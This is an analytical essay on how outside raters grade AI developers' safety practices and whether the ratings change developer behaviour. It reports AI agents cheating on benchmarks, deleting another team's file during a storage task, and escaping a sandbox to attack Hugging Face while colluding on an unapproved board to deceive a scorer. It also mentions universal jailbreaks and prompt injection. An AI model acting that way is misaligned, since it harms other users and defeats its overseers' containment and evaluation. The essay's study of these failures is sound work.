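FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how hard it is to get past models' safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions, seeking help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a reusable way past the safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

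Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a broader set of tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December. It contains 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which is when an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged how often each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

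| Developer | Summer 2026 Index | FAR.AI: cost of a universal jailbreak | Gray Swan: how often the model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5: none found, over $14,000 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-5.6 Sol: none found, over $14,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.5: $58 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

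Anthropic and OpenAI lead both tests and xAI does badly in both, which broadly matches the ratings of documents. Some of the more specific scores are also consistent with FAR.AI's order. On risk treatment, SaferAI gave Anthropic 41%, OpenAI 38%, Google DeepMind 27% and xAI 5%. On preventing misuse, Stein-Perlman gave them 12%, 5%, 4% and 0%, in the same order. This suggests that what developers publish about safeguards is related to how well the safeguards work, but the evidence is modest because it covers only four companies and the documents are older than the models.

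However, the sizes of the gaps are very different. Google DeepMind's 27% is much closer to OpenAI's score than to xAI's, but the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro was much closer to that of breaking Grok. The Index doesn't reflect this difference either. It gave both Google DeepMind and OpenAI a C for Current Harms, a domain that is supposed to include how well safeguards withstand attack. The panel had benchmark results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model FAR.AI tested, but its evidence ended almost two months before FAR.AI published. OpenAI's safeguards may also have improved between GPT-5.5, which the panel judged, and GPT-5.6 Sol.

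Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, built from defences that at least some developers already use. SaferAI's peer ceiling rests on a similar argument, that if one company can do something, others can too. A developer could raise its SaferAI score by copying a competitor's wording, but it would have to install working defences to meet FAR.AI's standard.

FAR.AI cautions that it tested a representative set of attacks, not every possible one, so a model that withstood them is not necessarily secure. The costs assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on what an attacker would probably have to spend, so the test can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

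Small differences in Gray Swan's results are no more reliable than small differences between document ratings. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would get 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A model that cheated occasionally in many scenarios could get the same score, though a customer might consider it a very different risk. Faisal reports a margin of error of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. This makes the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic uncertain, though both still clearly differ from Grok 4.7.

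Even two tests of safeguards can measure different things. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past them. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI reports the cost of finding a method that keeps working. A model that refuses almost every attempt could still have one reusable weakness, and so do well on Gray Swan's measure and badly on FAR.AI's. Similar differences in measurement divide ESG raters, and testing models directly doesn't remove them.

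Tests of models don't replace ratings of companies' practice either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal writes that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to stay isolated, exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better behaved than the models involved, but its 0.8% cheating rate doesn't measure whether OpenAI has become better at containing a model that misbehaves.

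### One grade for many models

A single score for each developer can also hide large differences between its models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. SaferAI's rating and the Index would give both models the same score, because both come from Google and fall under the same safety framework, board and whistleblowing policy.

The choice of model can change a developer's rank. With Gemini 4 Neon representing Google, the order on reward hacking is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, and its correlation with the Index's order for those four is 0.8. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google falls behind xAI and the correlation drops to 0.6. Google's models vary extremely widely, but Anthropic's vary too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Anthropic's two best models and more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

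How developers compare also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. A business whose agents browse the web might reasonably prefer Google's models, even though some OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less.

Part of the gap between the two Gemini models may reflect progress, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, but that progress wouldn't help anyone still using the older model. The Index mostly covers each developer's flagship model, so its panel could grade Google DeepMind on Gemini 4 without considering how Gemini 3.8 Flash behaves.

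## Whether ratings change what developers do

The main hope behind outside ratings is that developers will improve to protect their reputations. The best evidence would be that developers improve more after being rated than similar unrated developers do over the same period. It would also be evidence if a developer made a specific change soon after a rater asked for it, especially if nobody else was asking. A developer could also say whether a rating influenced it, though it might claim so to flatter the rater or deny it to avoid looking weak.

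Comparing rated and unrated developers is hard because raters cover nearly all the leading ones, but the deadline in the Seoul commitments allows a crude comparison. By December 2024, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had rated seven of the twenty companies that signed the commitments. Four of the seven (Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai) had no safety framework at that point, and two of them, Meta and xAI, had published one by March 2025. Of the thirteen companies that neither group had rated, seven had a framework by March 2025.

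The two groups of companies did about equally well, so the promise and its deadline probably mattered more than the ratings. But the numbers are tiny, some of the seven may have published before the ratings came out, and other raters had already scored Amazon and Microsoft.

### More developers answer the survey

Developers do disclose things because raters ask. Stanford's transparency team obtained hundreds of new facts this way, and more developers now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the AI Safety Index:

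| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

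According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to already public material in the first edition, and OpenAI declined to support the project. Among the six developers in that edition, the number answering rose from two to three to five over successive editions, then stayed at five. The three developers that joined the Index later have never answered. When Cumming announced in December 2025 that five companies had taken part "for the first time", three of them had answered before.

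The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the higher participation shows companies care. He may well have heard this from developers, but he runs the organisation that produces the Index.

The increase may have less flattering explanations. The first survey had 85 questions and the latest has 35, so answering takes less work. The institute also counts participation in its grades. In 2024 it took one step off the transparency grade of companies that didn't engage, and answering the survey is still one of the ten indicators on information sharing.

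Rivalry may also have encouraged companies to answer the survey. In *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) attributed OpenAI's rise to second place partly to its sharing information with the institute. Google DeepMind answered the next survey, but so did Anthropic, which was already in first place, so losing a place can't fully explain why companies responded.

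xAI went the other way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that it failed to submit a response for the first time since the Index began. This can't have been a reaction to its F, which came afterwards. Perhaps answering had seemed to bring xAI little benefit, since it had taken part three times and never got above a D overall.

Answering a survey is also a modest change. Tegmark gave Kulp the example of Google becoming more open about its whistleblowing policy, but Google still hadn't published the policy in July 2026.

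### What the institute asked for in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) listed changes that developers could make with "relatively modest effort". Many of the requests were specific enough to check later:

| Developer | Request in July 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Strengthen its draft framework and publish its tests in model cards | A fuller framework and a first model card in August 2025 |
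| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Released a policy after November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Still not public in July 2026 |
| Meta | Do more risk assessment and publish its tests | A long safety report on Muse Spark in 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | Publish the framework it promised in Seoul | None by July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Publish a framework and its tests | No framework, and no published tests for dangerous capabilities in its V4 model |
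| All seven developers | Publish a first concrete plan for controlling the very powerful AI they hope to build | None by July 2026 |

Z.ai is the only developer that has answered all four surveys, yet it hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. A company's willingness to answer a rater's survey is therefore poor evidence that it will do what the rater asks.

xAI's changes came soonest after the request. The institute made its recommendations on 17 July 2025, and xAI met two of them, at least in form, the following month. But xAI was already months late with the framework it had promised in Seoul, and it had just released Grok 4 without a model card. The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models also began to apply on 2 August. Any of these could explain the timing. The new framework also weakened some of the draft's commitments, which was the opposite of what the institute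 wanted.

It is also unclear whether a rating influenced xAI in an earlier case. SaferAI gave xAI a score of zero in October 2024, and SaferAI's founder hoped the company would "publish something in the next six months" (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). xAI published a draft framework four months later, in February 2025, but the Seoul deadline fell in the same month.

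### Whistleblowing policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI evidently wrote its whistleblowing policy before the institute published any grades. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) is marked as the October 2024 version, and the first edition of the Index came out on 11 December 2024. OpenAI may have posted the policy later than October, and Hardin listed its publication among the reasons OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind since the first edition.

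OpenAI was also under much stronger pressure from elsewhere. According to The Information, it faced criticism in May 2024 for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 1 August, US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that its agreements might be stopping employees from speaking to regulators. The Future of Life Institute itself wrote that OpenAI published the policy only after media reports about these restrictions. The Index therefore deserves little or no credit for the original policy.

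There is a better case that outside assessment influenced the next version of OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps with the Index's research on whistleblowing, evaluated the 2024 policy with a group of experts and gave its detailed findings to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI released an expanded policy in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive at any frontier developer and lists the gaps OpenAI addressed. AIWI also published its full feedback, so readers can compare its requests with the new text.

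AIWI made detailed requests and OpenAI then changed the relevant policy, which is close to what evidence of influence should look like. However, AIWI has an interest in showing that its work succeeded. OpenAI also had a legal reason to review its policy, because California's SB 53 took effect that month and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Even if the law determined the timing, AIWI's feedback may have influenced the changes OpenAI made.

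Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is probably the strongest candidate for a case where a rating changed what a developer did. On 17 July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to publish the policy. On 30 July, AIWI launched a public campaign asking all the major developers to publish theirs (WIN, 2025). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes AIWI also lobbying companies in private. By November, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic still had no public policy but had said in its survey response that it planned to share more soon. Anthropic then released a policy.

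SB 53 is a weaker rival explanation in this case, because it requires a way for employees to report problems but doesn't require the developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Index's effect is harder to separate from that of AIWI's campaign, because the institute and AIWI work together and made nearly the same request within two weeks. The Index may have added little to the campaign.

Other developers resisted. After Anthropic's release, AIWI still counted four of six major developers without a published policy. One company, which The Information doesn't identify, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

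### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

Meta rose to fourth place in the Summer 2026 edition, but it would have placed fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai fell below that score. The change in rank is therefore not evidence that Meta responded to the ratings.

Meta's improved score is more relevant. Its new safety framework and its report on Muse Spark broadly match what the institute had requested nine months earlier. The panel raised Meta's framework grade from D+ to C-, but its Risk Assessment grade only from D to D+.

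New legal duties, such as those in SB 53, could explain most of this. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, so it could explain even Meta's new material on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks from five developers, including Meta, to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. The launch of a new flagship model was also a natural time for Meta to publish a safety report.

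No law required Meta to answer the institute's survey, however. It was the only American developer that hadn't responded in December 2025, and it responded for the first time in 2026. This response is better evidence of the Index's influence on Meta than the framework is, though it concerns what Meta told a rater rather than how Meta manages risk.

A request that the law doesn't cover would be a more convincing test. For example, the institute also asked Meta to invest in safeguards that users of open-weight models can't easily remove. If Meta did that soon after a bad grade, new reporting laws would be a poor explanation.

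### How developers reply to their grades

Most of the developers' public replies don't address the criticism. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI told The Independent (*'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study*) that it was working with independent experts to build strong safeguards and test its models rigorously. Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework and said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". Neither company named a criticism it accepted or a change it would make.

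The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) received the same statement from Google DeepMind. xAI sent what appeared to be an automated message reading "Legacy media lies". The other six developers didn't immediately respond.

Mistral's reply to the July 2026 edition was more substantive. Mistral argued that the Index penalises open models, and also told Axios that it is itself a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a disagreement about what good practice means, and a developer that sincerely holds this view has little reason to change because of a low grade.

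In these replies, no developer objects that raters overlook its internal safety work, although one might expect that objection most. This may be partly because the survey lets developers describe unpublished work. Or they may think that a general statement attracts less attention than an argument about a particular grade. No developer says in these replies that a rating changed its practice either, so the evidence that ratings influence developers depends almost entirely on timing and on raters' own accounts of their effect.

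### Where the pressure hasn't worked

The Index's existential safety grades have barely moved in four editions:

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| Z.ai | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI improved from D- to D+, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind ended with the same grades they started with, and the other three failed every time. The panel and the evidence changed between editions, and reviewers may expect more as models become more capable, so flat grades don't prove that nothing changed. Still, in July 2025 the institute asked only for a first plan, "however imperfect", for controlling future systems, and a year later no developer had published one.

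As the number of ratings grew, leading developers also weakened their pledges to pause. Ratings may have slowed this change, and nobody can observe what developers would have done without them. But fear of a bad grade clearly wasn't enough to make Anthropic keep a promise that it thought would put it behind its competitors. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework even rose in the next edition. A policy team that looked only at the grade could reasonably conclude that dropping the pledge had done it little harm.

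The changes that best matched raters' requests were all fairly easy to make. Developers answered surveys and published or revised documents, but they did much less when a request would have limited what they could build or release. Companies whose ESG ratings were downgraded likewise improved little except their governance.

### Who else uses the ratings

Ratings could also work indirectly, by giving other people a reason to put pressure on developers. Journalists, the clearest example, have covered both SaferAI's ratings and the Index, and have asked developers to respond to their grades. This coverage prompted the replies above, but no one has shown that it improved safety practice.

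Campaigners also use the ratings. AIWI's launch announcement, published 13 days after the Summer 2025 edition of the Index, repeated its finding that OpenAI was the only frontier developer with a public whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, uses the results to argue for regulation. Tegmark told Hardin that the 2025 findings showed self-regulation "simply isn't working", and he told Kulp that developers should have to convince experts their models are safe before selling them. If that argument persuaded a legislature, the Index could have a large effect even on developers that had ignored their grades.

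Legislators scrutinise the same promises that raters follow. In an August 2025 letter, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaching its Seoul commitments by delaying the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also complained that its first model card said little about outside testing, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Trackers are meant to support this kind of complaint, but this doesn't show that the lawmakers relied on one. The letter didn't settle the problem, since six months later The Midas Project was pressing Google for new evaluations of its Deep Think update.

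eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises customers to treat the Index as a benchmark of how well a supplier governs itself, not as a ranking of products. It also suggests asking suppliers for current test results, plans for handling incidents and explanations of any material change to safety commitments. This is sensible advice, and a large customer that followed it might get answers that a nonprofit can't. But the recommendation isn't evidence that any company has chosen or rejected a supplier because of its grade.

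It is unclear how much regulators, investors and job seekers use the ratings. A regulator might cite one when opening an investigation, or a fund might name one as a reason for selling its shares in a developer. A survey could ask people who turned down a job offer from a developer whether the developer's grade affected their decision. Ratings may be most likely to influence developers through recruitment, because a developer depends on a small number of skilled researchers, many of whom could work for a competitor.

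## Independence, legitimacy and gaming

Nobody appointed the outside raters, the Seoul commitments don't name a judge, and no law requires a developer to accept a nonprofit's grade. A rater has the most legitimacy when it uses a standard that developers have already accepted. A company that signed the White House commitments can dispute how Wang and colleagues read its documents, but it can't deny making the promises. SaferAI took its criteria largely from other industries, and the AI Safety Index relies on the judgment of seven experts. Developers can more easily reject those standards, so it matters more who funds the raters, what they campaign for and which developers they have ties to.

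### Who pays the raters and what they want

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, says on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from AI companies or governments. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021 that partly serves as an endowment. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

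Elon Musk, who founded xAI, funded the institute's first research grants soon after it started in 2014. The institute gave xAI an F, so its grades show no sign that this link helped the company.

Jaan Tallinn's position is more awkward. He co-founded the institute, sits on its five-member board and has donated to it. He was also an early investor in DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025), and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director, but its finance page mentions only his donations. The board doesn't grade the companies, and the institute chose its reviewers partly for their lack of conflicts. Still, the institute's staff choose the indicators and prepare the evidence, so readers who see Anthropic in first place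 should know about his investment.

The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. In March 2023 it circulated a letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) says Silicon Valley did not heed the letter. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Low scores for developers would make it easier for the institute to argue for regulation. It can still grade fairly, though, and its Index ranks the leading developers in a similar order to other raters.

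SaferAI depends on philanthropic money. It wrote on the fundraising site Manifund that it planned to use the next $300,000 partly to hire researchers and to start paying its founder, Siméon Campos, who had been living on other grants. SaferAI also develops standards for managing AI risks, so it gains influence if developers adopt the practices it scores.

The Midas Project is much smaller. Its director, Tyler Johnston, reported having about $50,000 in the bank on its Manifund fundraising page, *The Midas Project*. Its biggest institutional grant so far had been $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn funded that organisation's 2025 grant round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The two watchdogs are therefore less separate than they look, though this is no evidence that they coordinate their findings.

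OpenAI has asked much more pointed questions about The Midas Project's money. During its lawsuit with Musk, it subpoenaed the nonprofit and Johnston personally. According to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, OpenAI suggested in the subpoenas that The Midas Project was working for Musk. It also demanded to know all the nonprofit's funding sources, including when and how much each donor gave. OpenAI had an obvious reason to ask about Musk, but a demand covering every donor is harder to justify and could discourage people from funding a critic.

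The Future of Life Institute interviewed Johnston about the subpoenas in a podcast episode titled *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics with Tyler Johnston*. The title is unfortunate because it could make the institute look biased when it grades how OpenAI treats people who speak up.

Stein-Perlman had no funder or employer to please when he ran AI Lab Watch. That removed one source of bias, but he also had no colleagues to check his judgments.

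### The institute's own survey and petition

Two of the Index's ten indicators on information sharing concern the institute itself. One records whether a developer answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether the developer endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

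The Future of Life Institute launched that statement, as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names it as the organiser. The institute defines the indicator by describing an open letter backed by a broad coalition and doesn't mention its own role, though it calls the statement its own elsewhere in the Index. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, also signed the statement, but he may not have graded this domain, since reviewers cover only some of the six.

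The effect on a developer's grade is small but not always negligible. Suppose reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight and treated each of these two as an A (4.0) or an F (0). One indicator would change the domain score by 0.4 (4.0 ÷ 10) and the overall score, which covers six domains, by about 0.07 (0.4 ÷ 6). Both together would change the overall score by about 0.13.

| Developer | Actual score | Hypothetical change | New score | Effect |
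|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Its leaders endorse the statement | 2.35 | C becomes C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | It doesn't answer the survey | 1.25 | D+ becomes D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | It doesn't answer, and its chief executive doesn't sign | 0.75 | Falls behind Alibaba Cloud |
| xAI | 0.65 | It answers the survey | 0.72 | F becomes D- |

These estimates are rough because reviewers choose their own weights and may ignore both indicators. The letter grades change so easily because the institute rounds scores down and several developers score close to a boundary.

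The indicators can also matter indirectly, because survey answers provide evidence for other domains. Z.ai is mentioned again for its chief executive's signature, under an indicator on how openly leaders discuss extreme risks. A third indicator in the same domain covers lobbying. To earn an A in the domain, a developer is expected to advocate stronger safety standards in public and to legislators, as the institute itself does.

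The institute has a good defence of the survey because it publishes the answers in full, so a developer that responds gives the public information. However, the developer can gain twice, once for responding and again for what it says.

The case for counting endorsement of the statement is weaker. The institute argues that endorsing it publicly commits an organisation to restraint, and Russell described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". But a developer could oppose a prohibition and still manage its risks carefully. Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader of a company in the Index to sign, yet Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety. The institute could report who signed without asking reviewers to count it.

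### SaferAI and the framework it helped to write

G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third in SaferAI's ratings with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but they don't mention whether G42 paid for the help.

G42 ranks where it does because of its governance score, which was 38% against a median of 20%. With a median governance score, its total would be (17 + 18 + 24 + 20) ÷ 4, or about 20%, behind Meta. SaferAI did not necessarily mark G42 generously, since a developer that takes advice from the people who wrote the test should do better on it, and G42 still lost three quarters of the available points.

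The bigger problem is with the peer ceiling, because G42 has the best score on several of the criteria used to set it. SaferAI is therefore partly using text it helped write as proof that developers can meet its criteria.

Readers can check the published reasons for G42's scores, which is a safeguard. A stronger safeguard would be to have another group score this framework, or to calculate the peer ceiling with and without it. The EU goes further with credit rating agencies by barring them from advising the companies they rate.

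### Raising a score without becoming safer

G42's case also suggests one way to improve a score, which is to ask the rater what it wants. There are others:

| What a developer could do | Rating it would affect most | Existing safeguard | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write firmer or more detailed promises | SaferAI | Published reasons for every score, and fines under SB 53 | Whether the developer keeps the promise |
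| Publish more documents | Stanford's transparency index and the White House study | Indicators that specify what a document must contain | Whether the information is accurate or useful |
| Answer survey questions selectively | AI Safety Index | Published answers, and zeros for missing details on whistleblowing | Whether the answers are true |
| Take advice from the rater | SaferAI | Disclosure | How much the advice raised the score |

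Firmer wording could raise a company's score considerably. Under SaferAI's July 2025 weights, setting a risk tolerance is worth almost 9 points out of 100, and OpenAI earned only 1.4 of them. If it wrote down a complete tolerance, with probabilities, severities and an account of how it chose them, it could gain about seven points, rising from 33% to about 40%, well past Anthropic. The new text would be valuable if it changed which models OpenAI released, but OpenAI would rank first even if it didn't.

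A company can't raise its score on Stanford's index just by publishing more documents, because each indicator requires particular information. But it can choose to disclose the information that is easiest to share. A developer that disclosed its water use and kept its risk tests private would score as well on those two indicators as one that did the opposite.

The Index's survey leaves developers the most freedom. Its instructions allow companies to skip any question that would be "difficult/inconvenient" to answer. Z.ai was penalized for skipping the whole section on whistleblowing, scoring 0 for the quality of its policy. For most other indicators, the institute has no fixed penalty for gaps, and each reviewer decides how to treat them.

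Part of Meta's whistleblowing score rests on a survey answer that outsiders can't check, because Meta hasn't published its main whistleblowing policy. Meta indicated that the policy covers breaches of its safety framework, and the institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting people who report them. But Meta also wrote that it was still developing its protocols for reporting such breaches. If the institute had given it 0 on that item until the protocols were ready, Meta's overall whistleblowing score would have fallen from 4.7 to 4.2.

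Companies also describe their own progress. The Index describes most of the measures in Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as fully operational, and implementation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. The description of Anthropic comes from the company's own survey answer. Anthropic may have done more than OpenAI, or OpenAI may have judged itself more strictly.

None of these cases proves that a developer set out to game a rating. Meta was open about its unfinished protocols, which a company trying to mislead would be unlikely to do. Intent is also hard to judge from public documents, because a company may publish the same text whether it improves its framework for good reasons or only to get a better grade. A developer's later conduct is better evidence, but SaferAI's method has no way to take points back from a developer that breaks a promise, as xAI did with Grok 4's missing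 model card.

### Firm promises and the risk of fines

SaferAI generally scores "we will" higher than "we may", but the fines in California's SB 53 give developers a reason to prefer "we may". A developer's policy team could therefore want firmer wording to improve its rating, while its lawyers want weaker wording to avoid a penalty.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers. Repeated violations, legal costs and bad publicity would add to that, but a developer would usually lose more by keeping a firm promise. One that promises to pause, for example, might have to hold back a model while its competitors release theirs.

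Fines aren't needed to explain cautious wording, since xAI had replaced its promise to notify law enforcement with "may notify" by August 2025, before SB 53 became law. Firmer policies also don't always score higher. xAI's heavily hedged policy on halting development scored as well as OpenAI's firmer one.

Developers can also avoid the choice by keeping separate legal and voluntary documents, as Anthropic does. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the legal document. That was reasonable if they wanted to judge Anthropic's fullest account of its risk management. But it is unclear whether the law's duty to follow a framework extends to the voluntary policy, so they may have given credit for promises that Californian regulators can't enforce.

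Raters could deal with this by scoring both documents and showing the difference. If a developer's voluntary policy scored 35% and its legal document scored 15%, readers would see how much of the voluntary policy the developer was willing to commit to under threat of fines.

SaferAI responds to developers worried about liability by saying that they are supposed to be accountable. That is fair, but developers also need some room to change a plan that turns out to be bad. In its framework, a developer could commit firmly to a result and leave the method open. For example, it could promise to keep the success rate of attacks on its safeguards below 1% and reserve the right to change its filters. That commitment would be specific enough to enforce without tying the company to outdated technology.

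### First place and a passing grade

Another objection is that any ranking makes the top company look good. Anthropic can rank first and still run risks that most people would consider unacceptable. Companies may also advertise their lead. The Future of Life Institute reports a concern about "safety-washing", in which companies present their product as safer than the alternatives although the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

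Raters reply that they grade against absolute standards. Anthropic's 34% from SaferAI and C+ on the Index are poor marks whatever its competitors got. The institute tells reviewers to hold all companies to the same expectations, regardless of size or country, and it concludes that even the strongest performers are "far from meeting adequate safety expectations".

This reply is mostly convincing, but the institute's presentation of the grades undermines it. Many Americans know a C+ as an acceptable, if unimpressive, school grade. The institute also describes only the three Fs as failing grades, which could make Alibaba Cloud's D- look like a pass. Its grading sheets show reviewers all nine companies side by side, which may lead them to compare companies despite their instructions.

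A rater could make the absolute standard clearer by stating the score a developer would need before it could responsibly release a model with a particular dangerous capability. Experts would disagree about what that score should be, but developers would find "no developer meets the minimum for a model that can help make biological weapons" much harder to use in an advertisement than "ranked first of nine".

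### Remedies for biased raters and unverified claims

Of the available remedies, published reasoning is best for finding bias or mistakes in the scoring. Anyone who suspects that SaferAI favoured G42 can read the quotation and explanation behind each score. Readers can't check the Index this way because its reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

A right of reply lets companies correct factual errors. Most companies in Stanford's first index used theirs, and their scores rose slightly. A developer that saw its entries before grading would probably also notice mistakes such as the survey answers listed under Alibaba Cloud, which never answered the survey. But companies may also use a right of reply to lobby for better scores, as some seem to have done with ESG raters. Stanford limited this in 2023 by accepting only evidence that was already public. Raters could also publish each objection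 and what they changed in response.

Every rater should disclose its interests beside the scores. This takes little effort and lets readers decide how much to trust a score, but it doesn't correct the score. SaferAI's footnotes about G42 are a good example, though a note in the results table would be harder to miss. The institute should state next to the indicator that it launched the Superintelligence Statement.

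None of these steps can show whether a developer does what it claims. Checking that requires access to internal records, staff and systems. An auditor with this access could read Meta's whistleblowing policy, check who can reach OpenAI's model weights, or find out whether Anthropic's safeguards were working on the day it released a model.

### Audits required by law and promised to the White House

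Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Until then, outsiders will still rely mainly on what developers publish.

Companies' commitments to the White House may produce results sooner. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors about a month before they know the standards.

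Audits will again raise the question of who pays. A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and the auditor may want to be rehired. The Index's reviewers already criticise outside safety tests on similar grounds, because some developers offer to pay the testers. Credit rating agencies faced the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors or limiting how long they serve, and a common fund like the one the Brennan Center proposed for election promises would also help.

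Auditors also need something definite to check. If a developer's framework states only that it "may consider" a pause, almost anything the developer does will comply, and passing an audit will show very little. Raters can judge from the text how much a developer has promised, and auditors can then check whether it kept those promises.
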